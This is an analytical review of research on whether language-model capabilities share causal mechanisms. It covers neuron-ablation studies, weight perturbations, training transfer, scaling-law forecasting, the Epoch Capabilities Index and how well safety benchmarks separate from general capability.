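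Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain imaging to find language-selective units. They picked the units whose activity differed most between language and a control condition. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), disabling these units significantly impaired performance on language tasks. The results for reasoning were mixed.

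*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that setting neurons to zero can push a network outside its normal range of states, which may harm performance regardless of what those neurons do. The method may have found outlier neurons rather than a language network.

The size of the lesion also matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports how disabling the units most involved in grammar affected performance on a grammar benchmark. Disabling 0.5% of all units had an average effect of 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Disabling 5% had an average effect of 15.17%, compared with 12.72%. The targeted lesion was more than five times as harmful as the random one at the smaller size, but only 1.2 times as harmful at the larger size. Reporting only the larger lesion, without the random control,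 would make the units look far more important for grammar than they are.

Jamaa and colleagues applied the brain-imaging method to arithmetic and to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In 16 models, they disabled the 1% of units that responded most, the 1% that responded least, or a random 1%. Disabling the most responsive units did no more damage than disabling the least responsive or random ones. On the MATH benchmark, disabling the least responsive units did significantly more damage than disabling the most responsive ones. Disabling the arithmetic units also lowered theory-of-mind scores more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did.

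This could mean that the two abilities share mechanisms, but more likely the method didn't find the relevant units. It used only ten stories of each kind to find the theory-of-mind units, and a unit can respond strongly to a task without contributing to the answer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a similar problem for Chinese and English in 17 models. Analysts could find some language-specific structure in most of the models, but which language it served and how cleanly depended on whether they ranked neurons by activity or by effect on the output.

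### Selective damage with a better method

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, by their estimated effect on the model's answers. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron scored highly if its activity differed between the two questions and the answer was sensitive to that difference.

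They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on a different task, replacing each selected neuron's activity with its activity on the other question in the pair. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
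| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The losses were selective, averaging 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains. Neurons chosen for another domain act as a control, arguably a stricter one than random neurons, because they matter for some task. The neurons also overlapped more within domains (12.9%) than across them (3.0%).

These results count against the idea that all tasks depend on the same few neurons, but the method would miss a general mechanism whose activity is the same for both of the questions being compared. Suppose a group of neurons keeps the model's attention on the question and is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. It would score zero and stay out of the top 0.1%, even if every task depended on it. Zeroing the selected neurons gave similar results, but it doesn't solve this problem because the selection had already left such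 neurons out.

Some of the overlap within domains may also come from the format of the questions. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two worked examples and asks for a one-word answer. Han and colleagues checked that similar wording does not explain all of the overlap. They also found that GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, separates language from reasoning but doesn't separate the three kinds of reasoning.

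Social reasoning had the weakest effect within its own domain, and another study suggests it is harder to separate from language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) examined theory-of-mind units in 20 models and found only mild evidence that disabling them harmed understanding of implied meaning more than general language ability.

### Changing the whole network

An October 2026 study altered every layer instead of selected neurons. A layer multiplies its input by large tables of weights, and each table strengthens some patterns in the input more than others. The strengths are called singular values. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, raised or lowered the contrast between them, with a setting α. At α = 0.2, a strength of ten times the average becomes about 16 times the average, and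 at α = −0.2 it becomes about six times. (The average here is the geometric mean, which stays the same.)

They tested five models on 118 subtasks from four collections of benchmarks. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

| Collection | α = −0.2 | Unchanged | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 16.7 | 44.7 | 28.8 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 35.3 | 49.8 | 47.5 |
| AGIEval (entrance and professional exams) | 33.4 | 41.9 | 35.1 |
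| BIG-Bench Hard | 38.6 | 45.1 | 35.2 |

Every score falls at both α = −0.2 and α = 0.2, but the losses are uneven. BIG-Bench Hard loses the least at α = −0.2, while MMLU-Redux loses the least at α = 0.2. If both changes had harmed only one general ability, the four collections should have lost points in roughly the same proportions each time.

Some scores rose, a few of them misleadingly. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on a set of questions about the order of events rose from 2.4% to 52.4% at α = −0.2. The mild distortion of the weights probably made the model give answers that the scoring program could read, rather than teaching it to order events. The same model scored 69% on MMLU-Pro but only 34.5% on the easier MMLU-Redux, so answer format probably lowered its MMLU-Redux score too.

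The rise on GSM8K is harder to explain. At α = −0.15, Llama-3.1-8B's score on these school-level problems rose from 32.4% to 55.1%, while its MMLU-Pro score fell from 44.7% to 32.1%. No answers counted as format errors before or after the change. But the prompt was to answer without showing reasoning, so the altered model may have followed that instruction less often and benefited from working through the problem.

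Luan and colleagues also tried to explain the score changes using factual knowledge, language understanding and deductive reasoning. Another model rated how much each subtask required each of these capabilities. Together, the three explained 82% of the variance in score changes on MMLU-Pro but only 26% across all 118 subtasks. They therefore capture some broad tendencies but leave most of the variation among individual subtasks unexplained.

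Luan and colleagues compare settings of α with the unchanged model, but the most important comparison would be with random weight changes of the same overall size. If random changes produced the same uneven losses, the pattern would show which benchmarks are sensitive to any weight change, rather than how capabilities depend on singular values.

### Interventions that change several things at once

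Training aimed at capability A can change capability B even if there is no causal link between the two. The training data may include some practice at B, or the training may change how the model presents its answers or overwrite what it had learned about B. The total change in B's score doesn't separate these effects from the effect of a causal link.

Overwriting can depend on the order of training. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they trained on mathematics first, the science score ended at 40.8%. Reversing the order of the same two data sets therefore changed the apparent effect of mathematics on science from harmful to slightly helpful.

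Researchers can separate some of these effects by reporting separately how often a model gives a readable answer and how often those answers are correct, as Rabern and colleagues did. They can also find effects that don't pass through A by using two training methods that raise A equally, as in the comparison of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Researchers can intervene much more narrowly on small operations. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave a model a table of people and asked for one person's job. They copied the internal state that recorded which person the model had selected, and inserted it while the model was answering a question about another person's city in a different table. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B then always returned the first person's city from the new table, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 83% of the time. The inserted state changed which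 person the model selected without changing the rest of the question.

They also took three operations from separate tasks (looking up a value, adding and comparing) and linked them to perform a new task. The chain was correct 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a reference that used the model's own states. This is unusually direct evidence that different tasks can use the same internal parts. But looking up a value in a table is a much narrower capability than mathematics or instruction-following, and nobody has yet transplanted one that broad.

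### Which mechanisms the results favour

The training results are evidence against the idea that gains spread only through one general ability. In the four-domain experiment, science training improved mathematics 5.7 times as much as logic, while puzzle training improved mathematics 1.4 times as much as logic. If gains spread only through a single factor, the two ratios should have been the same, because neither data set targeted mathematics or logic. However, these are single training runs with no control group, and there could still be a general ability that such training doesn't affect.

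Thomson's sampling theory fits better, because it allows a data set to improve one untargeted test much more than another. The reusable operations that Chen and colleagues found are the kind of element the theory describes. However, the overlap does not seem random, because tasks in Han and colleagues' study share far more neurons within a domain than across domains. That is closer to process overlap theory, which adds a few general processes that every task requires. Giving a complete and readable answer seems to be one of these. It multiplies with other skills, as in the validity scores (61.0% × 35.0% = 21.3%), and it can raise or lower scores on many benchmarks at once.

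Mutualism is harder to assess because it predicts that one ability will help another grow during later training. In the two-stage runs, training on mathematics before science gave a science score 2.5 points higher than training on science alone, but training on science before mathematics gave a mathematics score 5.0 points lower than training on mathematics alone. Under mutualism, both scores should have been higher, though forgetting could have hidden a small benefit.

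Training in every domain improved mathematics, while training in mathematics improved logic only a little. This asymmetry gives some support to a strict causal hierarchy. But mathematics training also improved science and programming, and in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, training on new kinds of constraint in instructions did not change performance on school-level mathematics. A causal order might still hold for particular base models and training methods, but so far no experiment has found one-way transfer that persists after controlling for format, forgetting and random rewards.

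## How would a causal structure change predictions of capability from scale?

Knowing the causal structure would help forecasters most when developers change how they train models. If training methods stay much the same, correlations are enough to predict a model's scores from its compute or its other scores. The causal graph that Jin and colleagues inferred can't simply be added to such a forecast, because it describes variants of one base model, and more pretraining produces a different base model.

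### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Fitting one usually requires models of several sizes trained in the same way, and most public families have only three to five. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead pooled 77 public base models from 21 families. Their observational scaling law consists of two equations:

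S = θ log C + ν

log-odds of success = βS + α

C is the model's training compute and S is its capability, which can have several dimensions. θ and ν vary by model family, while β and α are the same for all families. Families therefore differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

Suppose capability S has one dimension and equals log₁₀ C − 22 in one model family and log₁₀ C − 21.5 in another, where C is the number of training operations. Suppose also that the log-odds of success on a hard task are 2S − 3. With 10²³ training operations, models from the two families have capabilities of 1 and 1.5, so their predicted success rates are 27% and 50%. The first family would need about three times as much compute to reach 50%.

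Ruan and colleagues calculated S from the principal components of eight common benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), though so few models per family make a close fit easy to get.

Researchers can also calculate S for models whose compute is secret, because S comes from benchmark scores. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks. They also concluded from the weights in their prediction formula that programming ability drives agent performance, but those weights can't show that training a model to program would make it a better agent.

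Later researchers have refined the method. Kearns's structured capabilities model, which allows for measurement error, predicted performance on unseen benchmarks more accurately. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) adds prediction intervals for untested models. Neither refinement requires the capabilities to influence one another.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

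Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 1 scores 27%, and a model with a capability of 2 scores 73%.

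The researchers estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, about 19% of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both models' benchmarks. The scores don't determine the zero point or the size of the unit, so the researchers set both by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark.

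The formula assumes that one number captures everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues say this is not true and that they made the assumption for simplicity. The formula still fits well, explaining 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some of its errors are systematic. Claude models do better than the formula implies on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

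Compute does not appear in the formula, so the researchers linked it to capability separately:

C = k log F + b

F is training compute, and b covers everything else that makes a model better, such as improved algorithms or data. With the average k of 0.168, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.30 a year, so reaching a given capability took about six times less compute each year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to 50 times less compute, mainly because k comes from only three Llama families.

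### When predictions fail

A general score can predict performance on a new task even if nobody knows why the two are related. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests how well models forecast events in simulated worlds, compared its scores with the Epoch index for 24 models. All the correlations were positive, including rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.75 for two scores from a disease simulation.

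Such predictions can fail when training methods change. Ho and colleagues found that extending the capability trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers began releasing reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The researchers deliberately chose a bad moment for the forecast, so their result illustrates how a change in methods can affect a forecast but can't be used to estimate how often forecasts fail.

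A forecaster could use a causal order to work out which predictions should still hold after a particular change. Suppose capabilities A and B both have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. Among existing models, we can predict B as 0.5A or A as 0.5B. Developers then find a better way to train A and raise it by 2 in every new model.

- If A influences B and nothing else links them, B rises by 1. Predicting B from A still works, but predicting A from B implies that A rose by only 0.5.
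- If A and B correlate only because of an outside cause, such as model size, B does not change. Predicting B from A is then too high by 1.

Both cases produce the same correlations before the change, so a forecaster couldn't tell from past accuracy which prediction will fail. Even the correct causal graph would not show when developers will find a better method.

### What compute explains

Jin and colleagues predicted each model's benchmark scores from its pretraining compute and whether it had been fine-tuned. They also estimated the average effect of fine-tuning by comparing fine-tuned and pretrained models with similar compute.

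| Benchmark | Variance explained | Estimated effect of fine-tuning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | −4.4 |
| BBH | 57% | −0.9 |
| GPQA | 48% | −2.2 |
| MATH | 41% | +3.7 |
| IFEval | 36% | +13.9 |
| MuSR | 18% | +1.6 |

Even on MMLU-Pro, the typical prediction error is 0.63 standard deviations (√0.40), and on MuSR it is 0.91, only slightly better than predicting the average for every model. Jin and colleagues suggest that compute explains MMLU-Pro, BBH and GPQA best because many of their questions test knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining.

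The researchers warn that the fine-tuning estimates may reflect which base models people choose to fine-tune. For example, people may prefer Qwen models for mathematics because they expect larger gains. Suppose a Qwen and a Llama base model used the same compute but score 25 and 5 on MATH. If half of the pretrained models are Qwen and half are Llama, they average 15. If 80% of the fine-tuned models are Qwen, those average 21 even if fine-tuning does nothing. This apparent effect of 6 points would be larger than the 3.7 points in the table. The estimate for MATH also depends on the method, since the curves used for the middle column imply an effect of only 0.7 points.

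MATH and IFEval are also the benchmarks where predictions from compute were least accurate for later models. For each level of compute, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models exceeded the boundary fitted to the earliest period.

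This test barely penalises boundaries that are too high. If no new model reaches the boundary, 100% are below it, only 2 points from the target. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for a boundary that used compute and 3.6 points for one that ignored it. But the researchers' other measure does penalise boundaries that are too high, and it was also stable on the four benchmarks.

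### Total and direct effects

In a causal graph, the effect of one capability on another depends on what else may change. According to the published weights for Llama-3-8B, raising general problem-solving by one point raises mathematics by

2.76 × 0.27 + 0.06 ≈ 0.81

This is the total effect, and the product is the part that goes through instruction-following. If instruction-following stays fixed, only the direct effect of 0.06 remains. A 10-point gain in general problem-solving would add about 8 points to mathematics if instruction-following changes with it, but less than 1 point if instruction-following stays fixed.

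The total effect applies if instruction-following can improve along with general problem-solving, and the direct effect if developers train every model to the same standard of instruction-following. An analyst who predicts mathematics from both earlier capabilities would find a weight of only 0.06 on general problem-solving and might wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

The same calculation gives 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.70 for Qwen2.5-14B. These figures are as fragile as the published weights.

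Even reliable causal weights between capabilities would not predict the effect of more pretraining. Because the base model influences every capability directly, more pretraining could improve mathematics directly rather than through general problem-solving. More pretraining could also change the causal weights, which already differ between base models.

Jin and colleagues advise developers with enough compute to scale up pretraining, because gains in general problem-solving should improve more specialised abilities. This may be good advice, but the graph doesn't establish it. A better test would be to pretrain models with different amounts of compute, give them identical post-training, and repeat the experiment with instruction-following held at the same level.

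### Consequences for developers, forecasters and evaluators

The best strategy depends on which causal explanation is correct.

| | One general ability | Causal order | Separate skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use whatever training raises the general ability most cheaply | Consider training earlier capabilities to improve later ones | Train every skill that users need |
| Forecaster | Predict most benchmarks from one score | Predict later capabilities from earlier ones, and watch for new training aimed at the later ones | Forecast each skill from the data and compute spent on it |
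| Evaluator | Combine a few reliable tests | Test each capability in the order | Test every skill that matters |

Under a causal order, training the earliest capability isn't always the best way to improve a later one. With a weight of 0.27 from instruction-following to mathematics, a developer needs to gain 3.7 points in instruction-following to gain one point in mathematics. Training mathematics directly is better unless gaining a point in instruction-following takes less than 27% of the resources needed to gain a point in mathematics.

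Jin and colleagues recommend that evaluators give priority to general benchmarks such as BBH and MMLU-Pro, because the later capabilities depend on what these measure. But in their graph, more than half of the variation in mathematics among variants of one base model comes from the separate source for instruction-following. An evaluator who used only general benchmarks would miss most of that variation. They also recommend looking beyond total scores, which fits the graph better because a gain on MATH could come from instruction-following instead of better reasoning.

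If language models had one general ability, it would also be easier to predict their performance on untested tasks from existing results. Individual tests still wouldn't be interchangeable, because a benchmark can have flaws such as rewarding a particular answer format.

### Does capability have units?

Scaling laws often treat capability as a quantity with equal units, like temperature in degrees. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure has this property. We can often say that one model is more capable than another, but not that the gap between them is twice the gap between two other models.

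In the Epoch index, the size of each capability gap depends on the logistic curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rising from 50% to 88% takes two units of capability, and rising from 88% to 98% takes another two. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the first rise would take almost four times as much capability as the second. Ho and colleagues found that such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve, so the data don't show which gaps are equal.

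Lewis considers the exact shape of the curve a relatively minor problem, because other reasonable choices would leave the broad trend much the same. A more serious problem is the assumption that all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, differing only in slope and difficulty. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

The scale used to measure capability also affects whether progress looks steady or explosive. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score. Leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, which corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in time horizon each year.

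Lewis doubts that time horizon is proportional to capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this upgrade would have increased capability more than all earlier progress in AI combined.

Benchmarks also change as models do. Ho and colleagues estimate that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multistep reasoning appeared at about the same time, and that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The acceleration could partly reflect a switch to tests that suit reasoning models. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since steeper benchmarks are also compatible with a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues' method also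 detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive at any level, but says that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. One reader of Lewis's essay replied that temperature scales once disagreed too, and that engineers manage by building models that predict practical outcomes and checking them constantly. The reader suggested asking narrower questions, such as whether a model can complete a task that takes a skilled person a week.

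That reply is persuasive for forecasts of particular results, because people can convert a predicted index value back into a predicted benchmark score and check it, whatever the index's units mean. The reply doesn't work for claims that capability itself is accelerating, because those require each unit of the index to represent the same amount of capability.

Whether training capability A changes capability B doesn't depend on how we measure either one, but the size of a causal weight, such as 0.27, does. The choice of scale also matters when researchers infer the causal order from scores alone. HCA relies on straight-line relationships and on the shapes of distributions, and stretching one end of a scale can change both.

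### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Safety evaluators need to know whether a safety score measures anything besides general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that, across dozens of models, many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with both general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The paper proposes that safety research focus on goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

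Later studies suggest that "safety" is not a single dimension. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same capability usually ranked models similarly. But those meant to measure refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same kind. According to the paper, this doesn't make them bad benchmarks, since a concept such as bias may have several independent parts.

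The strength of the link between general capability and a benchmark score also depends on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested 20 models on R-Judge, a benchmark for judging whether an AI agent's recorded behaviour was safe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe cases, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but specificity, the success rate on safe cases alone, had a correlation of only 0.16. The link with general capability therefore probably comes mostly from recognising unsafe cases. The correlation for specificity had been 0.85 with the first nine models, so results from a handful of models can be very misleading.

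A high correlation between safety and capability doesn't show that scaling alone will make models safer. Recognising a dangerous action may require knowledge, in which case more capable models would get better at it without any safety training. But companies with more compute may also do more safety training, and that training could produce the same correlation.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting uplift, or how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, from a weighted sum of public benchmark scores. Studies with human participants can take months, so evaluators would use results from older models to estimate the risk from new ones. The predictors could differ by hazard, with graduate-level biology exams for biological risk and tests of programming and exploit writing for cyber risk. Like any other forecast, the formula could fail if developers start training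 the hazardous skill in a new way.

A general score is a weak safeguard even if it predicts well on average. Suppose it correlates with a hazardous skill at 0.73, the typical correlation between benchmarks, and both are normally distributed. About 7% of models with an average general score would still be more than one standard deviation above average on the hazardous skill. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. Its separate cyber index includes benchmarks missing from the general index and can cover models without a general score.

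Whether developers can limit a hazardous skill without reducing general capability depends on the causal structure. They couldn't if the skill depended only on one general ability, but they could leave a separate skill out of training or remove it afterwards. If skills formed a causal order, removing one that no others depend on would leave the rest intact, while removing an earlier one would also weaken the skills that depend on it.

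Correlations across ordinary models can't show whether a hazardous skill can be removed without harming other skills, because developers may have trained them all on the same data. The experiments by Han and colleagues are more relevant, because disabling neurons damaged some abilities while largely sparing others. But a hazardous skill, such as writing exploits, may share most of its neurons with a harmless one in the same domain, such as fixing security flaws. To find out, researchers would need to suppress the hazardous skill, test closely related harmless skills, and check whether further training brings the hazardous skill back.
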